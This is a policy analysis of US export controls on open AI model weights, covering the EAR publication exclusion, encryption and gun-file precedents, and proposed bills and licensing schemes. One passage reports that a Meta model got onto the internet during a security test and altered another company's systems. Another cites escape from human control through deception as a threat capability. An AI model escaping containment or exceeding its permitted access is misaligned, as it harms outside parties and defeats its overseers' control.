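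Kessler wanted companies to follow an executive order from early June, which told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models. Under the scheme, a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use.

The White House previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. During a review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Open models are exempt, and the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

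In theory, this gives publishing a second advantage. A developer of closed models has reason to fear a letter from BIS if it skips the voluntary review, whereas a developer of open models has no review to skip, and BIS has no jurisdiction over its weights after release. But the timing problem in the EAR also applies here, because every open model is closed until its developer posts it. As Axios describes it, the exemption doesn't make clear whether officials could ask to see an unusually powerful model that a company says it will publish next month.

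The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the August meeting said that extending the framework to open-weight models was under consideration. Since the framework is voluntary, an extension would not by itself create a licence requirement, but the government would learn about a powerful open release while BIS still had time to act.

### Has anyone published to avoid a licence?

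Several developers used the June order to advertise their models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three examples. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a model, and promoted it as available regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana then promised that its Fugu Ultra model offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

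Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three announcements were responses to the order. They show only that the sales pitch suited the moment, and they cite nothing from inside any of the three organisations about why it acted. Nobody trains a large model overnight, so the order can at most have affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it described the model.

The June order applied to Anthropic alone, so even if they are right about the motive, Z.ai, Sakana and the city of Rio had no licence requirement to escape. These developers were offering customers protection against losing access. A company in São Paulo that has downloaded a model can go on running it whatever Lutnick writes to the developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, similarly urged its own customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". The order gave developers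 a commercial reason to publish, because some buyers would now consider who could switch their model off.

An open release by itself proves little about whether a developer meant to defeat a US control, since developers publish for many other reasons, including to attract users and to get help from outside researchers. Stronger evidence might be an internal document showing that intent, or a company's switch from planning to sell access to releasing the model openly after hearing from BIS.

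Developers have also faced little control that they could escape by publishing. BIS never enforced the 2025 control on weights, and the June order lasted 18 days. Anthropic kept its weights private throughout, and OpenAI answered the government's request by releasing GPT-5.6 to fewer people. Both companies had a lot to lose by publishing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer with a weaker model and another source of income would do if BIS imposed a licence requirement that looked permanent.

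## Has the exclusion been narrowed before?

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already has two exceptions that keep certain material under control even after someone posts it online. Paragraph (b) covers encryption software. When that control began in 1996, it required a licence for nearly every country, but today most people who publish encryption code don't have to do anything. Paragraph (c), which took effect in 2021, covers computer files for making guns. It nearly bans posting them, though the files are still easy to find.

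### Encryption leaves the munitions list

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed cryptography as a munition. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) took it off the munitions list on 30 December, except for items made or adapted for military use. The Commerce Department took over the same day, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). (That bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS.)

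Under Commerce's ordinary rules, the move would have freed any published encryption program from control. To prevent that, the bureau made encryption software subject to the EAR "even when publicly available" and required a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. Two weeks earlier, a rule in the Federal Register (1996) had done the same for key escrow software only, keeping it under control after publication. In a key escrow system, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key so that officials with legal authority can read the messages.

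The bureau let anyone send a printed book of encryption source code abroad but required a licence for the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM. This followed from the government's claim that it was controlling the software's function and not its ideas. A reader in another country could easily get around the distinction by typing in the code or scanning the pages. The bureau knew this and was still considering whether to control code printed in a form that machines could scan. It reserved the right to do so. The exemption for printed code is still in § 734.3.

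Export rules have a special definition of export for encryption software posted online, but none for model weights. The definition was needed because a programmer in Ohio who put code on a server in Ohio had not yet sent anything across a border. Under the definition, now in § 734.17, making controlled encryption software available on a site that people abroad can reach is itself an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

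The Clinton administration used the control partly as a bargaining tool to get companies to build products that let officials recover the original text of encrypted messages. Companies that committed to doing so could export software with 56-bit keys under a licence exception that they had to renew every six months. For encryption, President Clinton also set aside the procedures for relaxing controls on goods that foreigners could buy elsewhere. He determined that exporting encryption could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not review the evidence without exposing secrets.

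### From a licence to an email

The licence requirement for published source code lasted about three years. In January 2000 the bureau let such code be exported without a licence or review, partly to take account of "open source" software development (Federal Register, 2000). The change did not cover code whose owner charged a royalty on commercial products built from it. In October another rule lifted the licence requirement for free object code (Federal Register, 2000).

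Developers still had to tell BIS where they had posted their source code, or send it a copy. The law firm Baker McKenzie says this notice remained a condition of release until BIS dropped it for most code in March 2021.

There is little evidence of how well the strict version worked. It deterred some publication, since Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, two academics who wanted to post encryption code, brought First Amendment lawsuits instead of posting it. But it could not have kept published code from foreigners, who were free to buy it in a book. A fair number of developers seem to have complied with the later notice requirement, because BIS estimated that its 2021 changes would cut email notifications by 80 per cent, according to JD Supra. The estimate does not show how many developers had never sent one.

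### What must a developer do now?

Paragraph (b) keeps published encryption software subject to the EAR if the software falls under ECCN 5D002, the control-list entry for encryption, and makes an exception only for certain object code. The exception for source code is in BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, so a developer who reads only paragraph (b) could think the law is stricter than it is.

The developer must first publish the source code. Charging royalties on commercial products built from the code mattered in 2000 but no longer does. The developer then checks whether the code uses "non-standard cryptography". According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, from the law firm Wiley, this generally means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published.

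| What the developer posts | What it must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with only standard cryptography | Nothing further | Not applicable |
| Source code with non-standard cryptography, reported by web address | Email the address to BIS and the government's encryption request coordinator | By the time the code goes online, and again if the address changes |
| Source code with non-standard cryptography, reported by sending a copy | Email a copy to both | By the time the code goes online, and again whenever the cryptographic functions change |
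| Object code whose source code meets these conditions | Nothing further | Not applicable |
| A free mass-market app whose source code is private | Classify the app as a mass-market item, or have BIS do so | Before offering it free to the public |

The timing matters because posting controlled encryption code is an export. A developer that publishes the code on Monday and sends the email on Tuesday has exported controlled software for a day. The developer does not have to wait for a reply, because the code stops being controlled once the email is sent. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source projects, applies the same two-part test and says that the second email address belongs to the National Security Agency.

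BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes the email as a condition for all public source code, but the regulation, which is binding, requires it in fewer cases. The guidance also explains that a product does not become public merely because it contains or calls on public code. A company that builds a private messaging program around an open-source encryption library has a new item and must classify it as a whole.

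### Gun files: from proposal to exception

In 2013 Cody Wilson's group Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. It fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, according to *Printing Violence* (2025) by Everytown, which campaigns for gun control. The State Department, which then controlled such files, effectively blocked their wide public distribution by denying registration to groups that wanted to post them, according to Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* (2021).

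In May 2018 Commerce proposed taking over export controls on most non-military firearms without changing § 734.7. Gun files would then have been exempt from those controls once somebody posted them. BIS received nearly 3,000 comments on the proposal, many from people worried about printed guns, and decided against exempting posted gun files.

The final rule, BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), added paragraph (c). A file now "remains subject to the EAR" if it meets all of these conditions:

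- it is software or technology whose purpose is "the production of a firearm, or firearm frame or receiver", covered by one of four control-list entries;
- it reaches people through "posting on the internet" in an electronic form (the rule's examples are AMF and G-code);
- it is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to produce the frame, receiver or complete gun.

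The frame or receiver is the part of a gun that holds the working parts together, and US gun law treats it as a firearm in its own right. G-code lists the movements that a printer or milling machine carries out.

BIS singled out the internet because files posted there were easy to get and hard to trace, and people could use them to make guns without any government knowing. That could help traffickers and terrorists and undercut American efforts against illegal arms sales. BIS conceded that the military usefulness of printed guns was "not significant" and that the printing technology still had limits, but it thought commercially viable printed guns were inevitable.

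BIS answered free-speech objections by saying that the files were "functional in nature" because they could make a machine produce a gun. It did not restrict books or magazines. People in the United States could still discuss the files, or send them to one another by hand or by post, as long as no foreign person received them.

A group of states sued, arguing that the rule was too weak. In March 2020, a judge blocked the transfer of gun files to Commerce three days before it was due, so the files stayed under State Department control. An appeals court lifted the order in 2021, and paragraph (c) took effect on 26 May of that year.

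### How far does the gun exception reach?

The states had found a weakness in the words "ready for insertion". People usually share gun designs as three-dimensional models, which a free program called a slicer turns into G-code for a particular printer. Read literally, paragraph (c) would not cover a model posted with a link to the slicer.

BIS responded with guidance, which it quoted in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). Under the guidance, a design file needs a licence if software can convert it into machine instructions "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation". This covers the way people share designs, but it is a loose reading of the rule's text. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) state that they do not replace the rule, so a defendant could still argue that a file that still needs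 conversion is not ready.

Everytown also worried that a website could advertise a file and deliver it by email. The worry seems misplaced for a private email to someone abroad, because a file that the public cannot get is unpublished and so still controlled. The gap exists only if a site emails the file to everyone who asks, which might count as publication without being a "posting".

International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) reports that files for 3D printing firearms qualify for no licence exception, and that BIS has a policy of denying licence applications. BIS presumes that posting a file releases it to the whole world, unless the person posting it knows that everyone downloading it is an American or Canadian national in one of those two countries. Files that were already online before 26 May 2021 also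 need a licence, as do copies that other people repost.

BIS was therefore willing to claim authority over files that the public already had, despite the argument that nobody can recall published information.

### What happened to the gun files?

The files spread anyway, both before and after the rule, so the State Department's control evidently restrained Defense Distributed much more than it restrained everyone else. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, users downloaded the Liberator's files more than 100,000 times in 2013, and the files stayed on many illegal file-sharing sites after they left the original website. The Washington Times (2018) reported that activists reposted gun files in August 2018 despite a court order, and that the state attorney general leading the case warned that the activists were breaking federal export law.

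The best count comes from a 2023 study by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, which Everytown cites. They found more than 1,000 designs in 2,100 places on the open web, including Google Drive and the programming site GitHub. Sharing accelerated from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022, as paragraph (c) came into force.

The study shows that anyone could still get a large collection of designs despite a near-ban on posting them. The rule may still have deterred some people, since printers were getting cheaper during the surge and Everytown thinks that tighter rules on gun kits pushed some people towards printing. The count also doesn't separate American publishers from foreign ones. One popular site claims more than 15,000 downloads of a semi-automatic pistol design, but that figure doesn't show how many downloaders were abroad.

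Many printed-gun designs came from outside the United States, and an American licence requirement does little about foreign files hosted on foreign servers. The FGC-9, one of the best-known printed guns, was designed by a former member of the German military, according to *3D Printed Guns in Europe*. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025) cites research that traced files and manuals on extremist channels to far-right designers in Europe. It also describes an alleged neo-Nazi in Sweden who tried to print an FGC-9 using information from online forums.

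Evidence of enforcement against people who post gun files is much harder to find than evidence of copying. BIS has nonetheless kept the rule. In September 2025 it rescinded most of a 2024 regulation that had tightened controls on gun exports, but it kept the new control-list entries that paragraph (c) now cites.

### Could BIS do the same for weights?

The two exceptions show that BIS can narrow the exclusion by regulation, without a new statute. BIS can also act quickly. The main encryption rule took effect the day it appeared, six weeks before the deadline for public comments. Everytown notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts Commerce from the usual duty to consult first.

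BIS would go further by making an exception for weights, however. Both earlier exceptions preserved controls on material that was leaving the munitions list. The Bureau of Export Administration stressed in 1996 that its rule involved "no new curtailment of exports", and it did not change the rules for published software that Commerce already regulated. Published weights have never been controlled, so an exception for them would take away a freedom developers now have.

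ECRA directs Commerce to focus its controls on items that could pose a serious national security threat. BIS decided that printed guns met this standard even though they had little military value. By that reasoning, the weights of a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would easily qualify. Controlling them might still be unconstitutional. The court that let the gun rule take effect in 2021 did not decide whether posting gun files is protected speech.

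### Are weights more like encryption or gun files?

Like gun files and encryption software, weights are functional. A weights file does nothing until a computer runs it, just as G-code does nothing until it reaches a printer. But a gun file makes one object, while a general-purpose model can translate a letter or help write malicious code. Weights are closer in this way to encryption, which protects both bank customers and criminals. A rule against posting weights would block far more harmless use than the gun rule does.

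Both exceptions also left people free to publish on paper. That option would be useless for weights, because a model with a trillion parameters, printed at 5,000 numbers to the page, would fill 200 million pages. Researchers could still publish papers about how the model works, but controlling the electronic file would in practice prevent them from freely publishing the weights in any form.

BIS would also find weights harder to describe than gun files. For guns it could use an established legal term, "frame or receiver", and it still needed guidance on file conversion. The AI Diffusion Rule used the number of training operations, which was only a rough proxy for what a model can do. The encryption rules suggest one way to narrow a control, since BIS no longer requires notice when code uses standard or published methods. Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 applied a similar idea when it exempted some closed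 models in light of published ones.

A weights rule might work better than the gun rule, mainly because there would be fewer publishers to check. Anyone with a home computer can design a printed gun and post it anonymously, but only a few organisations can train a leading AI model, and BIS knows who the American ones are. It could check their planned releases, which it could never do with thousands of hobbyists. This advantage lasts only until a model is first released. If BIS then treated reposts as it treats reposted gun files, every student who shared a copy of the model could need a licence.

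As with printed guns, some of the supply is foreign. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai publish their own models, which would remain available if an exception bound only American developers. BIS could try to control these models by reviving its 2025 rule on foreign-trained closed weights and extending it to open ones, an option it did not have with the FGC-9. A Chinese company would then need an American licence to post its own model on a Chinese website.

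## What ways of narrowing the exclusion have been proposed?

Proposals to control open weights differ mainly in what they restrict. Some would require developers to take a step such as notifying the government, waiting, or getting a licence before posting a powerful model. Others would leave developers free to publish but restrict things such as the chips people need to run a model or the use of Chinese models in the United States. Two bills in Congress, the ENFORCE Act of 2024 and Senator Josh Hawley's bill of 2025, could have covered published weights despite the exclusion in § 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), although neither mentions published material.

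### A new exception in § 734.7

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add a paragraph to § 734.7, alongside those on encryption software and gun files, to keep published weights above some threshold subject to the EAR. The motive, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, is that the AI Diffusion Rule left most open-source development outside the controls.

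The new paragraph would only give BIS jurisdiction. To require a licence, BIS would also have to write a control-list entry like the old ECCN 4E091. BIS would be wise to define posting weights online as an export too, as it has done for encryption software.

The simplest threshold is the number of training operations, because a developer can count them before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill on safety testing in which Hawley and a Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, used that measure. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it, so the threshold would be slow to change. That is a serious drawback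 because training runs grow every year, and 10^26 would probably already cover many unremarkable models.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. The June 2026 executive order on reviewing advanced models called for a benchmarking process to decide which are "covered frontier models". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judged that the process was almost certainly unfinished when Commerce acted against Anthropic later that month. Capability is closer to what the government worries about, but a developer can't tell whether its model is covered until the tests are final. Open weights also need more demanding tests than closed ones, because testers have to find out what other people could modify the model to do.

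### Notice and a waiting period

A notice rule would require the developer to notify the government before a release, and perhaps to supply test results or the weights. The encryption rules are a precedent for requiring notice by email, but not for a waiting period, because a developer may send the email at the moment it posts the code. For weights, the waiting period would matter more than the notice. Congress could make the voluntary 30-day review in the June 2026 order compulsory and extend it to open models.

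During those days officials could test the model, warn companies whose software it can attack, or ask the developer to hold back the release. They could also issue an interim final rule to stop it. A notice rule has to specify what happens if officials object. If the developer may go ahead anyway, the government gains information and some time to prepare. Letting officials extend the wait indefinitely would in effect require the developer to get a licence.

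Critics of the current arrangement think voluntary review has already moved in this direction. The free-market R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order against Anthropic amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the June executive order had disclaimed, and that it involved even less process than the voluntary scheme.

### Licensing the release

Under a licensing rule, the developer could not post its weights until the government approved. Export licensing suits this poorly, because an ordinary licence allows a named exporter to send a stated item to a known recipient, often on conditions. An open release has no known recipient and reaches every country at once, including those for which BIS normally refuses licences. The official handling the application would in practice be deciding whether anyone in the world may have the model. If BIS applied its usual country policies,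 it would turn down almost every application, as it does for gun files. If it approved one, it could not impose conditions on people who later downloaded the file.

Such an official would need a standard. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office on governing frontier models, contains a definition that might serve. It treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This test is sensible, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had found such benefits and risks extremely difficult to estimate for open models.

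A less drastic proposal would let the government choose how a model is released. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess each model's risks, with independent oversight by industry bodies or the government. A model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers, while less risky models would stay open to all. The article opposes export controls because they would force developers to check who their users are and would do nothing about misuse by Americans. Sorting models by risk avoids both problems for most releases. However, a model judged too risky for open release would be restricted more tightly than under an export control, because the American public couldn't get it either.

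In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls on Congress to require review before release for both open and closed models. The government would ban any model that failed and enforce the ban through cloud companies and model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this business decision should not exempt the newer model from testing.

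MacCarthy is persuasive about that, but less so about the objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. But the developer of a closed model usually runs the fine-tuning service and can refuse a customer, which isn't possible when someone already has the model's weights. The objection is a reason to test open models with their safeguards off and fail any that are dangerous in that state.

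MacCarthy's plan relies on domestic safety law, so it would not amend the EAR. It would still apply to developers before publication, when § 734.7 now lets them decide whether to publish. Any such scheme raises free-speech questions, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues for building First Amendment protections into it whether or not weights are speech.

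### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024, Republicans Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, to include "covered artificial intelligence systems", and it expressly counted model weights as part of a system.

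The bill covered AI systems above a capability threshold. For the first year, a system was covered, regardless of its safeguards, if it "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its examples of such tasks were making it much easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A system also qualified if it could reasonably be expected to have such capabilities, for instance because it resembled a model in which they had appeared unexpectedly. Commerce had 365 days to write a permanent definition with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

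The bill's wording suits open weights unusually well because it takes account of what a model could become after somebody modifies it. But the bill let the president require a licence rather than requiring one itself.

Supporters of the ENFORCE Act stressed its restraint. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) describes the bill as giving BIS the authority to stop transfers to China, with enough flexibility to avoid unnecessary harm to American innovation. *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as imposing no new controls and only settling that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems.

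The bill would have let the president require Americans to get a licence to export covered systems, "including items that are not subject to control" under the existing statute. Published weights could easily fit that description. The president could also have required a licence for activities that support the use of a covered system, and posting its weights for everyone might well count. Commerce could then have required a licence for an open release without changing § 734.7, much as § 744.6 already restricts what Americans do for foreign weapons programmes, even when the items involved are outside the EAR.

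The bill did not say that posting weights is an export, so a developer could have argued that the exclusion still applied. A court might hesitate to read a general phrase as ending a decades-old exclusion. The power also covered only "United States persons", so a Chinese company could have kept publishing its own models.

A short section at the end of the bill would have weakened another possible protection. The Berman Amendment shields informational materials from sanctions, but not if the government already controls their export. It identifies those controls by referring to a 1979 export law that Congress has since replaced. The bill would have substituted a reference to ECRA, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee described as an update. But the new reference was to the section of ECRA that would have contained the new licensing power, making it easier for Commerce to argue that requiring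 licenses for published weights took them outside the amendment's protection.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed the bill in a letter to the committee. SIIA (2024) argued that licensing is a poor fit for AI models because they are "constantly learning and adapting" and engineers keep fine-tuning them. This description fits a hosted product better than an open release, because a weights file does not change after the developer posts it. The argument is stronger for the many versions that other people make from the file, each of which might need its own assessment. SIIA also noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, had recommended export controls on chips and chip-making equipment but not on models.

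The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 May 2024 by 43 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). It went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Hawley's bill on AI trade with China

U.S. Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable open model. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he described the bill's aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

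Starting 180 days after enactment, the bill would ban the export to China of any technology or intellectual property "that could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and the import of any that China had developed or produced. It has no threshold or licensing system. A separate chapter would forbid Americans to carry out AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, or to transfer information about such research directly to them. Companies that broke those research rules could be fined up to $100 million, and individuals up to $1 million.

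The bill has no exception for published material or fundamental research. Its export ban borrows ECRA's definition of "export" but is not limited to items subject to the EAR, so a developer could not rely on § 734.7. Its definition of intellectual property includes every work under copyright. Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to send a machine-learning textbook to a library in Beijing.

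Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, conclude in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that, under the bill, an American researcher who puts AI code online would be exporting it if a Chinese institution downloaded it. A large company might be able to screen who downloads its files, but a student or a start-up could not. They add that the bill would overturn the protection of fundamental research that dates from President Reagan's directive, NSDD-189.

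Their reading is plausible but open to argument, because the ban on transferring research covers only intentional transfers that go "directly to or from" China. Someone who posts a file for the whole world could argue that they made no such transfer. However, the general export ban doesn't have this limit, and few developers would want to risk violating it.

The import ban would have had equally large effects. Gupta and Reddie note that engineers at Chinese institutions have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, which most American AI developers depend on. An American company would have had to trace the origin of all its code or stop using the most common tools in the field.

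The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. LegiList (2025), a site that tracks legislation, records no action after that.

### One release under three designs

Suppose a company in Denver has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to post the weights on 1 March 2027. The model is about as good as a Chinese one that anyone can already download. It refuses to write attack code with its safeguards on, but after a few days of fine-tuning, testers get it to break into a wide range of systems.

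The table shows each design as if BIS or Congress had adopted it in a plain form, and as if Commerce had used its power under the ENFORCE Act to require licenses for open releases.

| Design | Does it cover the model? | What must the company do? | What happens on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in § 734.7 above 10^26 operations, with a licence for every destination | Yes, on the operation count alone | Apply to BIS and wait | No release without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse because the file would reach China |
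| Notice 30 days before release, above 10^26 operations | Yes, on the operation count alone | Notify BIS by 30 January | The company posts the weights unless the government has taken some further step |
| ENFORCE Act's capability definition, with a licence | Yes, because of what fine-tuning brings out | Apply to Commerce and wait | No release without a licence, and the test results would count heavily against one |

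If fine-tuning had revealed nothing dangerous, the ENFORCE definition would probably not cover the model, but the other designs still would. If the company had instead used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens, it would need a licence to post that model under the ENFORCE definition, but not under either operation-count rule.

None of the designs, as described, accounts for the Chinese model that is already online. BIS could add an exemption for models no better than the best public one, as Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 did for closed models. The Denver company could then release its model, and so could any later company whose model only matched one that a foreign developer had published.

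### Controls at other chokepoints

Developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied elsewhere, at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that many users have to go through and that a few suppliers control. Published weights can't be one, because everyone with a copy can supply them to others.

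The dispute over Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggests that suppliers still have some control at two points. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he also said that Moonshot had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers. If he was right, Moonshot needed answers from an American model and American-designed chips before it had a model to publish. Anthropic could try to cut off the answers, and BIS could restrict the chips.

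The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies at the second of those places. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered, but such a company could still rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre. The rule closes that gap by also requiring a licence for chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers.

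The duty continues after delivery, so if a data centre in the Gulf, for example, takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days or risk losing future chips. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks run because it doesn't regard them as a comparable threat.

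BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that they would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

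The Denver company could ignore this rule when it posted its weights, and a laboratory in Shanghai could download them the same day. But if the laboratory wanted to rent thousands of American chips in Malaysia to train the model further or sell access to it, the data centre might need a licence. The rule limits what a Chinese company can do at scale with an open model without changing § 734.7. It does little to stop a small group that needs only a few machines.

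The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS require a licence for the remote use of advanced chips, such as through rented computing power, whereas the November rule requires a licence to supply the chips. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes an earlier version of the bill as broadening the export-control system to cover use of advanced chips through the cloud, and warns that controls can be too strict and broad. Since the bill applies to controlled items, it would not give BIS power over a published model, though it could cover the chips on which a customer runs that model.

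According to Congress Docket, S. 3519, a Senate bill on remote access, would require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how the new licensing was working, including how to protect privacy and reduce compliance costs. A clear statute would also help closed developers, because the June order against Anthropic left them unsure how much authority BIS thinks it already has to regulate remote access.

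Other bills from 2026 also did not address the publication of model weights. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), whose sponsors include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would require a licence for advanced chips going to companies in China, Russia and other named countries, but not for model weights. Congress would get 30 days' notice before BIS approved a licence. Existing licences would end at once, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for AI competition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, appears from its title to address foreigners copying closed models.

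### Chinese open models in the United States

By the summer of 2026 the political argument was less about what Americans publish than about what they download. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. In Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma sets out the responses that the administration was reportedly considering or had left open:

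- putting Moonshot on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence;
- an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models;
- sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "on the table".

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what people can send to the company, so Americans could still download K3. Moonshot could also still download American open models, because the listing covers only items subject to the EAR, and § 734.7 excludes published weights from the EAR.

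Sanctions would conflict with the Berman Amendment if the Treasury tried to ban downloading the weights. They would have more effect on paid dealings. For example, Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it, which an American cloud company could not sign if Moonshot were sanctioned. An order on hosting would be the broadest of these measures in practice, because most businesses get open models through a platform rather than from the developer.

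Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted concerns the government's own purchases and systems. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, and OpenAI, which sells closed models, signed a few days later. The signatories also argued that the government should not treat distillation as theft, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for cases of real misappropriation.

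*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that mandatory safety testing is the right answer to the risks of a model from any country, including China.

In November two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report by the committees they chair. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese open models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress had warned against it, because it was cheap and it worked. The report finds that Chinese models are already in wide use across the economy and much of this use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract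 work and sensitive infrastructure.

Sharma identifies a weakness in the comparison with Huawei. A company can keep a copy of a weights file on its own machines indefinitely, so the supplier can't switch it off. She thinks the dependence comes from needing the next release, and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that come to support a family of models. China might also restrict supply itself. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights.

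The first group of recommendations in the chairmen's report is headed "Build the American Alternative". The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open model that competes with Chinese models at the price and performance the market demands. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

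This was already the administration's stated policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to release their weights, and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It gave economic reasons, such as the needs of start-ups and of businesses that can't send sensitive data to a closed model's owner. It also gave the strategic reason that American open models could become worldwide standards in business and research.

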